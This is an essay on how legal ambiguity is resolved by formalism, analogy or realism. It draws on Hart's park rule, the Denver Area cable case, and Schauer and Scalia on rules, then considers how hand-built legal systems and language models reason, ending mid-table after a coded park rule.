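# Formalism, analogy and realism in resolving legal ambiguity, and what they imply for machine legal reasoning

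## Legal ambiguity and the three ways of resolving it

Legal ambiguity is doubt about what a legal text requires in a particular case. It can affect a statute, contract, will or constitution, and someone usually has to resolve it, because a court cannot decline to decide the dispute before it. Legal theorists describe three main ways to do this. A decision-maker can apply the rule as written (formalism), extend the rule of an earlier case or a statute to similar but not identical facts (analogy), or weigh the purposes, values and likely consequences at stake (realism). The American law professor Wilson Huhn set out this scheme, using these names, in 2003.

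The methods sometimes lead to different results, which has long divided judges and scholars. This now also concerns people who build or use computer systems for legal work, because a system that answers a doubtful legal question must use some method to reach its answer.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

Strictly speaking, a text is ambiguous when it can have two or more distinct meanings. The lexicographer Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, gives the example of a dispute over whether "chicken" meant only young broilers or also older stewing hens. Grammar can also make a text ambiguous. In a statute against those who "knowingly transport, receive or possess" an item, "knowingly" may apply to all three verbs or only the first. Sometimes the words are clear but what they refer to is not, as when a contract called for shipment on the *Peerless* and two ships had that name.

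A vague word, such as "prompt", "reasonable" or "substantial", has one meaning with unclear limits. Drafters often choose such words for their breadth. Courts and lawyers routinely use "ambiguity" to cover both vagueness and multiple meanings, along with most other kinds of interpretive doubt.

Judges usually treat a provision as ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation. Garner observes that "reasonable" is itself vague, so the test has borderline cases too. Judges also have motives for not finding ambiguity. In a criminal case, ambiguity may bring in the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant where the law is in doubt. In a contract case, it may lead the court to read the document against the party who drafted it. Garner describes a common sequence in which a trial court, an appeal court and a final court give the same sentence three incompatible readings, and each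 insists that its own is the unambiguous one. Judges' statements about the clarity of a text are therefore weak evidence of how clear it was.

### Why rules run out

The standard illustration comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who used it in a lecture at Harvard in 1957: "A legal rule forbids you to take a vehicle into the public park." The rule plainly keeps out an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart probably took the idea from a 1931 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a statute against moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

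Hart returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called this feature of general words their "open texture". The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had already used the phrase in 1945, and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces it to William Kneale, who suggested it as a translation of a German expression meaning the porosity of concepts.

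Better drafting reduces the doubt without removing it. Lawyers have canons of interpretation, which are standard maxims for reading legal texts, but the canons also consist of general words and need interpreting themselves. Hart thought the doubt also had causes deeper than language. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are not settled in advance. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The lawmakers who banned vehicles chose peace and quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they never weighed peace and quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, because the question had not occurred to them. Research into their intentions will not help, because they had none on this point. Whoever decides the case has to choose between these interests, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

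US national parks faced a similar ambiguity over electric bicycles. The National Park Service's *What terms do I need to know?* (2019), a set of definitions first issued in 1983, defined a bicycle as a device "propelled solely by human power" and a motor vehicle as any vehicle that is self-propelled or runs on electric power, with exceptions for snowmobiles, motorized wheelchairs and craft on rails or water. Visitors later began arriving on e-bikes, which have both pedals and a motor. According to the Service's *General Provisions; Electric Bicycles* (2020), the Secretary of the Interior acknowledged uncertainty in 2019 about whether e-bikes were motor vehicles, and noted that federal land managers were treating them inconsistently. After receiving more than 17,000 public comments, the Service removed e-bikes from the definition of "motor vehicle" and let park superintendents allow them where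 they allow ordinary bicycles.

The wording did not require that outcome. The US Forest Service defined e-bikes as a type of motor vehicle in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Bicycles (E-Bikes) on Federal Lands*. The new park rule did not end the doubt either. The Park Service had first planned to cover motors of less than 750 watts, but it found that many manufacturers sell motors of exactly 750 watts and raised the limit to include them. The rule still does not cover electric scooters or mopeds.

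Critics largely accepted Hart's account of the penumbra but disputed his account of the core. Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that applying a rule requires understanding its purpose, even when the application seems plain. He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial.

### Easy cases, hard cases and standards

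A hard case is one that the existing rules and precedents do not plainly settle. Most cases are easy, and people seldom notice them as legal questions. A driver sees the sign and parks outside the park. According to Schauer, Hart devised the park example to make this point against the American legal realists, many of whom had studied difficult appeals and concluded that law in general was indeterminate. People rarely pay to litigate a question with an obvious answer, so the cases that reach appeal courts are an unrepresentative sample. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, conceded in 1930 that litigated cases are atypical, comparing their place among disputes with that of homicidal mania or sleeping sickness in normal life. Anyone who tests a judge or a computer program on published appeals is using the same unrepresentative sample.

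How often hard cases arise depends partly on whether lawmakers write rules or standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable speed", leaves the result to be judged on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains that traffic law needs both, because careless driving takes too many forms for any one measurable test to catch. Hart thought rules suited conduct in which one feature nearly always outweighs everything else. Killing is the clearest example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to state. Where the important circumstances vary too much for a rule, the law uses a standard such as due care, and people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what they were required to do.

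Rules and standards differ in degree. A standard can be clear in some cases. For example, a driver who doesn't stop, look or listen at a railway crossing has ordinarily not taken due care. Rules also have doubtful cases, as the park example shows.

### Precedent

Law also guides conduct by example. A precedent is an earlier decision that binds or guides later ones. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, court decisions are a source of law alongside statutes. Hart compared statutes and precedents to two ways of teaching a child. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat at the door and says that this is the right way to behave. The second son has to work out which parts of the performance matter, such as whether he must use his left hand or put the hat under the seat.

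The spoken instruction seems far more certain, but this advantage shrinks in borderline cases. When it is unclear whether something is a vehicle, the decision-maker can only ask whether it is sufficiently like the plain case, a motor car, in relevant respects. The written rule then works much like a precedent, though its words still narrow down which features count.

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, describes how each ruling on a disputed phrase becomes a fixed reference point for later ones, until a newcomer can place most new cases among the old. A town with decided cases on tricycles, ambulances and prams has a more definite park rule than a town with an identical sign but no decided cases.

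### Formalism, analogy and realism

In *The Stages of Legal Reasoning*, Huhn (2003) distinguishes the three methods by how the facts relate to the rule. In formalism, the decision-maker applies the rule because the facts match its terms. In analogy, the facts are only similar to its terms. In realism, the decision-maker balances the interests that the possible outcomes would affect.

A formalist argument has the structure of a syllogism, in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the legal result is the conclusion. The main task is to define the rule's terms so that they include or exclude the facts. Formalists usually rely on the plain meaning of the text, but for Huhn they can also draw a specific rule from legislative history or a specific tradition. Huhn uses the word "formalism" without disapproval, whereas Hart used it for the vice of hiding or minimising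 the choices that open texture makes necessary.

Courts most often draw analogies from precedent. When an earlier case is "on point", meaning that its facts match in every respect that matters, its rule governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* likewise reserves "precedent" for cases that are the same and "analogy" for cases that are similar. Reasoning by analogy begins when the match is imperfect, or when several earlier cases could apply and the court must find the closest. Courts also reason by analogy from statutes, extending a provision to facts just beyond its wording.

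Realism in Huhn's sense is policy analysis. The decision-maker imagines the consequences of each reading of the law, identifies the interests it serves, judges how important those interests are and how likely the reading is to advance them, and then balances them. An English appeal court came close to this in 1951, in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor, and the law forbade the use of a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of that Act, reasoning in part that the regulations protected road surfaces and that iron wheels could damage them. The decision conflicted with another value, that criminal law should give clear warning of what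 it punishes.

Vincent Wellman, Richard Warner, and the federal judge and scholar Richard Posner had each divided legal reasoning into three forms before Huhn did, though they used different names.

| | By the terms of the rule | By similarity | By purposes and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellman (1985) | deduction | analogy | practical reasoning |
| Warner (1989) | deductive model | analogical model | ideal reasoner model |
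| Posner (1990) | syllogistic reasoning | reasoning by analogy | practical reasoning |
| Huhn (2003) | formalism | analogy | realism |

What Huhn added was chiefly the claim that courts move through the methods in this order when a case is hard.

### A mobility scooter at the park gate

Suppose that a man who walks with difficulty rides an electric mobility scooter up to a sign reading "No vehicles in the park".

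A formalist defines "vehicle" and checks the scooter against the definition. If a vehicle is a wheeled conveyance that carries people or goods, the scooter is one and must stay outside. Had the sign barred "motor vehicles" and the National Park Service definitions applied, a formalist could well have let the rider in, because those definitions exempt motorized wheelchairs. But the exemption covers only devices "suitable for use in indoor pedestrian areas", and it might be unclear whether a large scooter is "suitable".

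Someone reasoning by analogy looks for decided cases. Perhaps a court has allowed a hand-pushed wheelchair in and kept a motorcycle out. The scooter has a motor, like the motorcycle, but it is slow and serves the same kind of user as the wheelchair. If those similarities matter more than the motor, the rider may enter.

A realist starts from the purpose of the ban. If it is meant to protect quiet and pedestrians' safety, a slow electric scooter threatens neither very much, while excluding it would keep some disabled people from using the park. A realist would therefore allow the scooter, perhaps with a speed limit.

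In 2009 James Brown Jr. rode a mobility scooter along the pavements of Grand Rapids, Minnesota, to a car dealership with a blood alcohol level of 0.17 per cent, about twice the limit for driving a car. He was convicted of drunk driving, but a state appeal court overturned the conviction. As the Associated Press reported in *DWI Conviction Reversed For Disabled Scooter Rider* (2011), the judges held that under the wording of the traffic regulations the scooter counted as a wheelchair and Brown as a pedestrian.

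Two years later the same court had to classify a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeler. MPR News' *Court* (2013) quotes both sides. The majority found that the Segway, like Brown's scooter, belonged to a class of devices that the traffic chapter excludes from its definition of "motor vehicle". Judge Roger Klaphake dissented, relying on the impaired-driving code, which covers every self-propelled vehicle and exempts only those "moved solely by human power". All the judges applied statutory terms to undisputed facts. They disagreed about which definition governed, and a commitment to following the text does not by itself settle that.

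### Two senses of "realism"

Experiments on judges and language models often use "realism" in another legal sense. Descriptive realism is the claim that things other than legal rules, such as sympathy for one of the parties, in fact lead judges to their decisions. It goes back to the American legal realists of the early 20th century. According to Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, they took the doubtful cases to show that laws cannot be rules, though Llewellyn's remark about sleeping sickness shows that not all of them went that far.

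Huhn's realism is a method that a judge can openly adopt and defend, whereas descriptive realism is a factual claim about what causes judges' decisions, and it can be true of judges who never mention policy. If Brown's judges had felt sorry for a disabled man and then looked for a definition that would free him, their opinion would read as formalist, yet the case would support descriptive realism. A judge who weighed noise against access in a published opinion, unmoved by the rider's charm, would be using Huhn's method but would give descriptive realism no support. An experimenter can test for sympathy by varying how likeable one party is, while keeping the law and the relevant facts constant, and seeing whether the decisions change. A change would not show that anyone had analysed policy.

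### Two kinds of machine

Computer scientists have approached these methods with two kinds of system. In the older kind, people write the legal knowledge in by hand, as rules or as descriptions of decided cases. *Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) identifies HYPO and CATO, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the main systems built on analogy. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, note that researchers have also modelled rules, the balancing of factors and the use of policies. Such a program can draw only the distinctions its author gave it. For example, one that Silverman wrote for the park rule could not tell a statue from an ordinary vehicle. The newer kind is the language model, an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and reason. It needs no hand-written definition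 of "vehicle". Caputo points out that it interprets a rule through its own sense of the words, which may differ from what the people who wrote the rule intended. A programmer can inspect a hand-written system to see which method it follows, but researchers have to infer a language model's method largely from how its answers change when they change the case.

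## One Supreme Court case reasoned in all three ways

Huhn's main example is a dispute about cable television. From 1984, federal law required American cable operators to lease some of their channels to outside programme makers and barred the operators from controlling what those outsiders showed. Congress partly reversed this in 1992, when section 10(a) of a new cable act let operators refuse any leased-channel programme they reasonably believed depicted sexual or excretory activities or organs in a "patently offensive" way. Programme makers and viewers challenged the act under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press".

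*Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996) was a hard case because a cable operator plays two roles. It selects channels, much as an editor selects articles, and it carries other people's programmes, much as a telephone company carries calls. The Supreme Court upheld section 10(a) by seven votes to two, but no line of reasoning won a majority. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, who excerpt the opinions in their casebook on American constitutional law, think the justices mainly disagreed about whether one clear standard should govern all regulation of cable television.

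### The appeals court's syllogism

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (1995), had already upheld the section on formalist grounds in *Alliance for Community Media v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court reasoned that the First Amendment restricts only the government, and that under section 10(a) a private company decides whether to refuse a programme. The refusal therefore lacks what lawyers call "state action" and cannot violate the First Amendment, so Congress may permit it. According to Huhn, the court thought this an easy case under existing law.

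Other judges accepted the same major premise but rejected the conclusion. In 1993 a panel of the D.C. Circuit found section 10(a) unconstitutional, but the full court later set that ruling aside. Chief Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting in part, thought sections 10(a) and 10(b) together amounted to state action. The Supreme Court also found state action, because the challengers were attacking a statute, which is an act of Congress.

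The full appeals court relied on definition to reach its minor premise, but it also had to compare cases before it could apply the rule by its terms. The panel had relied on a 1967 precedent about state action, and the full court answered that no "analogous" Supreme Court decision had gone so far.

### Thomas and Kennedy: two analogies, opposite results

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three justices, started from a distinction between broadcasters and publishers. In 1969 the Court had given broadcasters weaker First Amendment rights because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In 1974 it had struck down a Florida law that gave people a right of reply in newspapers that attacked them. Thomas concluded that a cable operator was more like a publisher. A bookshop owner does not have to stock every author, and the editor of a collection does not have to print every essay.

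Thomas reasoned that forcing an operator to carry outsiders' programmes was also a kind of forced speech. Section 10(a) gave operators back part of the editorial freedom Congress had taken from them. The programme makers had no constitutional right to use someone else's cable system, so they could not complain when Congress narrowed their access to it. He voted to uphold the section.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for two justices, compared the operator of a leased channel to a telephone company. Both are common carriers, which must carry other people's messages. Kennedy then compared common carriers to public forums, such as streets and parks, because both guarantee open access to a means of communication. When the government shuts speech out of a public forum because of its content, courts apply "strict scrutiny," under which the law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling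 interest.

Kennedy accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest but thought section 10(a) served it badly. Children could still see indecent programmes if an operator chose to carry them, and adults lost access if the operator refused. He voted to strike the section down.

Thomas and Kennedy used the same method and knew the same precedents but disagreed about the result. Each comparison was accurate but left out some people's rights. Thomas counted only the operators' rights, while Kennedy treated those rights as "extinguished" in these channels and counted the rights of programme makers and viewers.

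### Breyer's balancing

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, declined to decide whether leased channels were public forums or whether operators were common carriers. He pointed out that the effects on programme makers, viewers, operators and children would be the same whatever label the Court chose. He asked instead whether section 10(a) dealt with an extremely important problem without restricting speech more than necessary.

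Breyer weighed the protection of children and the operators' interest in editing their own channels against the programme makers' interest in reaching an audience. It mattered to him that the section only permitted operators to refuse programmes, because that might make some programmes disappear, whereas a government ban certainly would. Adults could also find similar material on tape or in theatres. He voted to uphold the section.

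The act contained a very similar provision, section 10(c), for public access channels, which operators provide under agreements with local governments. Breyer balanced the interests again and voted to strike this one down. Operators had never had editorial rights over those channels, and local bodies already supervised what appeared on them, so the section would do little for operators or children while putting borderline programmes at risk. Although Justice Sandra Day O'Connor balanced the same interests and had joined Breyer's reasoning on section 10(a), she disagreed with him here. She found the differences too small to matter and would have upheld both provisions.

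### Shared facts and shared values

Breyer did rely on one analogy, to *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). In that case, the Court had upheld a ban on indecent broadcasting as applied to a radio station that played the comedian George Carlin's "Filthy Words" monologue in the daytime. Huhn uses Breyer's treatment of *Pacifica* to distinguish two kinds of analogy.

In a formalist analogy, the judge applies an earlier rule to a new case if the facts of the two cases are similar enough. In a realist analogy, the judge asks whether the values behind the earlier rule are also at stake in the new case. The leading opinion in *Pacifica* had classified the ban as a restriction on content and given offensive speech a lower value. Breyer adopted neither step, but he took from *Pacifica* a concern for children exposed to a medium that reaches into the home with little warning, and he weighed it against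 the other interests. The same concern helped him distinguish a 1989 decision that struck down a ban on indecent commercial telephone messages, because a telephone service is much less likely to expose children to such material by accident.

Realist analogies address a difficulty that the law professor Steven Burton called "the problem of importance" in 1985. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, and a judge has to decide which of these count. *Pacifica* was about radio and *Denver Area* was about cable, but a judge cannot tell from the facts alone whether that difference matters. Huhn argues that the judge can decide this only by asking what the earlier rule was for. If the rule was meant to protect children at home, it makes little difference whether a programme arrives by radio wave or by wire, but the difference could be decisive if the rule was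 meant to ration scarce frequencies.

This argument also makes it hard to find a purely formalist analogy in *Denver Area*. Thomas's comparison with bookshops depended on the value of editorial freedom. Kennedy's comparison with public forums depended on the value of open access, at a time when public debate was moving from the streets to electronic media. Huhn himself identifies both values in the opinions. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander goes further and denies that analogy is a distinct form of reasoning. It may be better to distinguish Huhn's two kinds of analogy by how openly a judge states the values behind a comparison. Stating the values does not settle which matters more. Editorial freedom and open access are both First Amendment values, and Thomas and Kennedy ranked them differently.

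### The argument over balancing

Kennedy called Breyer's opinion "adrift". He argued that when standards are settled, people whose speech the government might try to suppress know in advance how a court will test the law. Without settled standards, he thought, the strictness of the test depends on the pressures of the day. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined Thomas's opinion, had defended rules on similar grounds in 1989. Kennedy agreed that cable raised new and complex questions, but he thought this was a reason for judges to seek help from neighbouring areas of law rather than rely on their own opinions about good policy.

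He also found Breyer's results inconsistent. Breyer had voted to strike down section 10(b), which made operators put offensive leased programmes on a separate, blocked channel that subscribers could unlock by written request. Yet Breyer upheld section 10(a), which let operators drop such programmes, even though section 10(b) guaranteed them at least some access to an audience.

Breyer replied that Kennedy and Thomas were bringing in law the Court had developed for very different settings. He accepted that established standards suited the vast majority of speech cases. But telecommunications was changing quickly, and he thought it unwise to commit the Court to one analogy for all future media. Justice David Souter added that television and the internet might soon share a receiver, so a standard for one could have unforeseeable effects on the other.

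Kennedy feared that judges with wide discretion would protect unpopular speech too little, while Breyer feared that a rigid test would stop the government from dealing with a serious problem. Commentators at the time mostly sided with Kennedy. Within a month of the decision, Goodale (1996) reported in the *New York Law Journal* column *Caught in Breyer's Patch* that Breyer's opinion had received uniformly bad reviews.

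### What a program would need

A programmer who wanted to reproduce these opinions would have to supply different information for each.

| Opinion | Inputs | Result for section 10(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court | A definition of "state action"; the fact that a private operator makes the decision to refuse | Upheld |
| Thomas | Cases on publishers and broadcasters; a description of the operator's roles; an instruction to put its role as editor first | Upheld |
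| Kennedy | Cases on telephone services and public forums; the same description; an instruction to put its role as carrier first; the strict scrutiny test; a judgment about less restrictive alternatives | Struck down |
| Breyer | A list of the people affected and their interests; a weight for each interest; estimates of how far the section would protect children and how many programmes it would keep off the air | Upheld |

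A program that modeled the appeals court's reasoning would be the simplest, but nearly all of its argument would depend on the definition of state action, and the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view of that. Programs that modeled Thomas's and Kennedy's reasoning could share one database of precedents. They would differ mainly in which of the operator's two roles they ranked first, and someone would have to supply that ranking.

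Breyer's weights would be the hardest input to set, because he gave no numbers and wrote only that the problem was "extremely important" and that the restriction was not "unnecessarily great". A programmer could find weights that lead to upholding section 10(a) and striking down section 10(c), as Breyer did. Slightly different weights would lead to upholding both, as O'Connor would have done, and nothing in the opinions would show which set was correct.

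### Do courts use the methods in order?

Huhn argues that in hard cases courts move through the three methods in sequence. A court first tries to define the terms of an existing rule. If that fails, it looks for an analogy. If the facts are too new for any analogy to hold, it balances the interests directly. In his account, analogy connects the other two methods because competing comparisons bring out the values that the court will later have to balance. Huhn does not think the later methods are better, and he notes that Scalia would regard balancing as a last resort.

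Besides *Denver Area*, his evidence comes mainly from disputes over reproductive technology. In one California case, a married couple arranged for a surrogate to carry an embryo genetically unrelated to either of them, and the husband filed for divorce a month before the birth. The trial court found that the wife had not become a mother in any of the recognised ways, because she had no genetic tie to the child, had not given birth to her and had not adopted her. It concluded that the child had no legal parents. In 1998 an appeal court reversed this decision by analogy. Under California law, a man who consents to his wife's artificial insemination is the child's legal father even without a genetic tie, and the court extended this reasoning to both spouses.

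In a Tennessee case, a divorcing couple disagreed over seven frozen embryos. The trial court treated the embryos as children and awarded them to the wife, who later wanted to donate them to another couple. An intermediate court implied that they were property. In 1992 the state's highest court rejected both comparisons and decided that the husband's interest in avoiding parenthood outweighed the wife's interest in donation.

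These cases show that judges use all three methods and sometimes turn to another when one gives a bad result. They are weaker evidence that the methods follow a sequence. The Tennessee dispute, as Huhn describes it, began with analogy, and he says the courts in the surrogacy cases had not yet fully balanced the interests. *Denver Area* contains all three methods, but different judges used them. The appeals court ruled before the Supreme Court because that is the order in which courts hear cases, and Thomas, Kennedy and Breyer published their opinions on the same day without persuading one another. Huhn also chose cases that illustrate his claim, whereas a proper test would need cases chosen without regard to how the judges reasoned. Finally, judges may write their opinions in a different order from the one in which they reasoned.

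Later cases, too, only partly support the idea that the Court was moving from doctrine to balancing. Huhn could point to a 2001 case in which the Court balanced privacy against free speech without using the standard test. But in 2000 it had applied strict scrutiny to a law on sexually explicit cable channels and struck it down. Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, and Breyer dissented. Two of the justices who had joined Breyer in 1996, John Paul Stevens and Souter, voted with Kennedy.

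Huhn partly allows for such reversals. He argues that the law moves in cycles, in which rules accumulate exceptions until they become standards, and standards accumulate precedents until they become rules. This is plausible, but it makes the sequence harder to test, since a move in either direction would fit the theory.

### The argument from psychology

Huhn also draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children's reasoning develops. According to Piaget, children learn to handle rules and concrete relations between about seven and twelve, and abstract ideas and hypothetical situations after that. Piaget watched boys aged 10 and 11 prepare for a snowball fight. They spent their time electing officers, writing rules and settling on punishments, and had to go home before anyone had thrown a snowball. Later researchers found a similar progression in children's ability to complete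 analogies. Children of nine or ten could complete "black is to white as hard is to soft", but could not complete more abstract analogies, such as "food is to body as water is to ground", until 11 or 12.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed comparable stages for moral reasoning. He asked people whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. One 17-year-old answered that society would break down without laws against theft, but seven years later said that life was more important than property. Huhn matches formalism to the earlier kind of answer and realism to the later kind, with analogy spanning the two.

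Huhn reports that many psychologists, perhaps most, no longer believe that people move through fixed stages, because the same person may reason at different levels about different problems. Carol Gilligan, a former colleague of Kohlberg's, objected that he had based his stages on a study of 84 boys and had undervalued care for others. Huhn therefore proposes only "soft" stages, which appear in order and build on one another but are not rigid.

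Even if the psychology were sound, it would not establish Huhn's legal claim. It concerns the order in which children acquire abilities over many years. Judges already have all of these abilities, and knowing the age at which they learned to follow rules does little to predict which method they will try first in a given case. Kohlberg's theory also ranks later stages above earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with Huhn's view that none of the legal methods is superior.

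### Principles and legal internalism

Two other accounts of legal reasoning do not fit neatly into the three methods. The first comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave him the property, but the court refused to let him have it, relying on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong.

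For Dworkin, a rule either applies or does not, while a principle has weight and can give way to other principles. The principle that no one should profit from their own wrong, for example, gives way when someone trespasses on land for so long that the law grants a right to use it. Although this weighing resembles realism, Dworkin distinguished principles from policies, which aim at some benefit for the community. On his view, the judges in *Riggs* were enforcing a requirement of justice that was already part of the law, so they did not need to predict whether their decision would deter murder.

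Huhn could count principles as realism, since his definition covers values as well as consequences. But that would blur the difference between principles and consequences, which matters in *Denver Area*. Kennedy argued in part that the government may not single out speech it dislikes, even by means milder than a ban. This is easier to understand as a claim of principle than as a forecast of harms and benefits. Dworkin's account still leaves judges with the difficulty of weighing, because Thomas could appeal to a principle against forced speech, and a judge would need some way to decide which principle should prevail.

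In the second, more recent account, *Legal Internalism as a Mode of Reasoning*, Balganesh and Zhang (2025) reject the common remark that all lawyers are realists now. They argue that rules and concepts still drive legal reasoning, which remains largely deductive and heavily dependent on earlier decisions, even though lawyers accept that judges make law. They call this "legal internalism" and present it as a method separate from both formalism and realism. In their account, doctrine and rules have three functions, which they call "translation", "saliencing" and "normativization".

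Legal internalism describes Kennedy's opinion quite well. He knew he was extending the law to a new medium, cable, yet he worked through the established categories of common carrier, public forum and strict scrutiny. Huhn has to divide this reasoning between analogy and the application of a rule, while Balganesh and Zhang can treat it as one method. If "saliencing" means that doctrine makes some facts stand out, it also partly answers the problem of importance. A lawyer trained in First Amendment law would immediately notice whether a restriction depends on what a speaker says, and would pay less attention to the kind of wire that carries the speech. In *Denver Area* that training was not enough to produce agreement, because existing doctrine made both of the cable operator's roles stand out.

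## The case for formalism, and how rules are written as code

Kennedy's complaint that Breyer's opinion was "adrift" is part of a wider defence of deciding by rule. Schauer (1988) made that defence in *Formalism*, at a time when hardly any judge or scholar would accept the label "formalist". He first separated two things that critics meant by the label.

Some critics use "formalism" to mean concealing a choice. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours and treated the freedom to sell one's labour as part of "liberty" by definition. But a person can understand the word "liberty" and still deny that it covers unregulated labour contracts, so the justices had presented a political choice as a matter of meaning. Schauer agreed that this was a fault. Other critics use "formalism" to mean following the terms of a rule even when another result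 seems better, which Schauer thought could be a virtue.

His example is a Vermont election dispute. In July 1986 a state senator named Hunter filed his nomination papers at 5:03 p.m., three minutes after the legal deadline. The county clerk rejected them, saying she would not break the law, "not for Jesus Christ himself". Hunter argued that he was late because her office had wrongly told him to come in person. He won in court, apparently because an earlier Vermont case had excused a missed deadline when officials caused the mistake. The wording of the deadline was clear, so the dispute was about whether the judge had to apply it.

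Schauer argued that a rule must sometimes prevail over its own purpose to count as a rule. If officials set it aside whenever it failed to serve its purpose, they would reach the same results by consulting the purpose directly, and the rule would be only a rule of thumb. On this view, Fuller's military truck shows that the words of the park rule can conflict with its purpose, but not that the words have no meaning of their own.

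Appealing to a rule's purpose does not end the difficulty either, because purposes have further purposes. Suppose the town bans vehicles to keep the park quiet, and wants quiet because it pleases the residents. An Olympic champion comes home with a popular president who cannot walk, and the park is the only suitable place for their motorcade. The motorcade would disturb the quiet but please the residents. If the deeper purpose always takes priority, no statement of a rule or of its purpose ever binds anyone.

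### Scalia's four reasons

Schauer left open which parts of the law should work this way. Scalia (1989) argued in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* that appeal courts should announce general rules wherever they can, rather than decide each case on its particular facts and leave later cases open. He had admired the case-by-case approach as a law student, and he gave four reasons for changing his mind.

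Scalia argued that rules promote equal treatment, or at least the appearance of it. Children will accept a ban on television, he wrote, but not a ban that spares a brother or sister. Similarly, a litigant who loses where an earlier one won will not be satisfied to hear that the earlier case had nine relevant factors and this one has ten. Rules also make the law predictable, and Scalia wrote that at times "even a bad rule is better than no rule at all". He thought a law nobody can predict is unjust in a similar way to Nero's edicts, which the emperor is said to have posted high on columns, where people could not easily read them.

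He also argued that rules make judges less arbitrary. A judge who announces a rule has to follow it in the next case, even when he would prefer the other side to win. If he decides "on balance" instead, he can go the other way next time, and critics will struggle to prove the two decisions inconsistent. He argued that rules also give judges courage. When a hated criminal must go free, a judge can more easily face an angry public by pointing to a rule laid down in earlier cases than by saying that the considerations came out slightly in the criminal's favour.

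In *Denver Area*, Breyer and O'Connor weighed the same interests and disagreed about section 10(c), which supports the point about arbitrariness. But Thomas and Kennedy, who relied on established doctrine, disagreed too. Rules bring Scalia's benefits only when judges agree about which rule applies and what it covers. Schauer similarly says that predictability requires the public and the judge to sort things into the rule's categories in the same way.

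Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, object on different grounds. They argue that the US Constitution itself often prescribes standards, including in its grants of power to Congress and the president, so a judge who follows its original meaning cannot always prefer rules. Scalia himself expected to use standards sometimes. In a passage that Huhn quotes, he predicted that he would, "for my sins", write some balancing opinions.

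### The price of a rule

Critics of formalism have long objected that every rule covers too much or too little. A ban on vehicles that is meant to preserve quiet keeps out a silent electric golf cart but lets in a brass band. In one old story, a surgeon in Bologna opened a patient's vein in an emergency and was prosecuted under a law against drawing blood in the streets. In a well-known legal joke, a statute defines a small bird as a two-legged animal covered with feathers, and a judge finds that a pony with a feather pillow on its back qualifies because an animal with four legs also has two.

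Schauer concedes nearly all of this. Rules, he writes, "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity by mandating the inaccessibility of excellence". A person who must follow a rule can never do better than one who considers everything and judges it well. He replies that predictability "comes only at a price", and that giving up the best decisions can be worthwhile because many people judge badly. If a park official may ask whether a particular vehicle defeats the purpose of the ban, the official must decide whether that purpose is quiet, clean air, preventing accidents or something else, and may then apply it wrongly. Schauer therefore thinks the main question in the absurd cases is who should have the power to declare a result absurd.

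Schauer suggests a compromise he calls presumptive formalism, in which the decision-maker follows the literal rule unless the result would be preposterous. The golf cart is still excluded, because excluding it is unnecessary but not outrageous, while the war memorial is allowed. He admits that this presumption might fail in practice, because officials might never depart from the rule or might depart from it whenever they like.

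This defence works only where officials with discretion would do more harm than the rule does in cases it fits badly, and whether they would varies between areas of law. A filing deadline is a good candidate for strict treatment, because a fixed time is easy to obey and officials could otherwise favour their friends.

### The park rule in three clauses

Formalism is the easiest of the three methods to program, because a syllogism already has the form of an if-then statement. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, exempts those with a disability permit, and withdraws the exemption from any that can go faster than 8 miles an hour. A programmer could write:

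```
X may not enter
    if X is a vehicle          <-- no clause defines this
    and not [X is exempt]

X is exempt
    if X has a disability permit
    and not [X loses its exemption]

X loses its exemption
    if X can exceed 8 miles an hour
```

The program treats "not" as satisfied when it fails to prove the statement in brackets. It lets in anything that it cannot show to be forbidden. Here is how it handles three arrivals, if the user classes all of them as vehicles:

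| | Delivery van | Slow mobility scooter | Fast mobility scooter |
|---|---|---|---|
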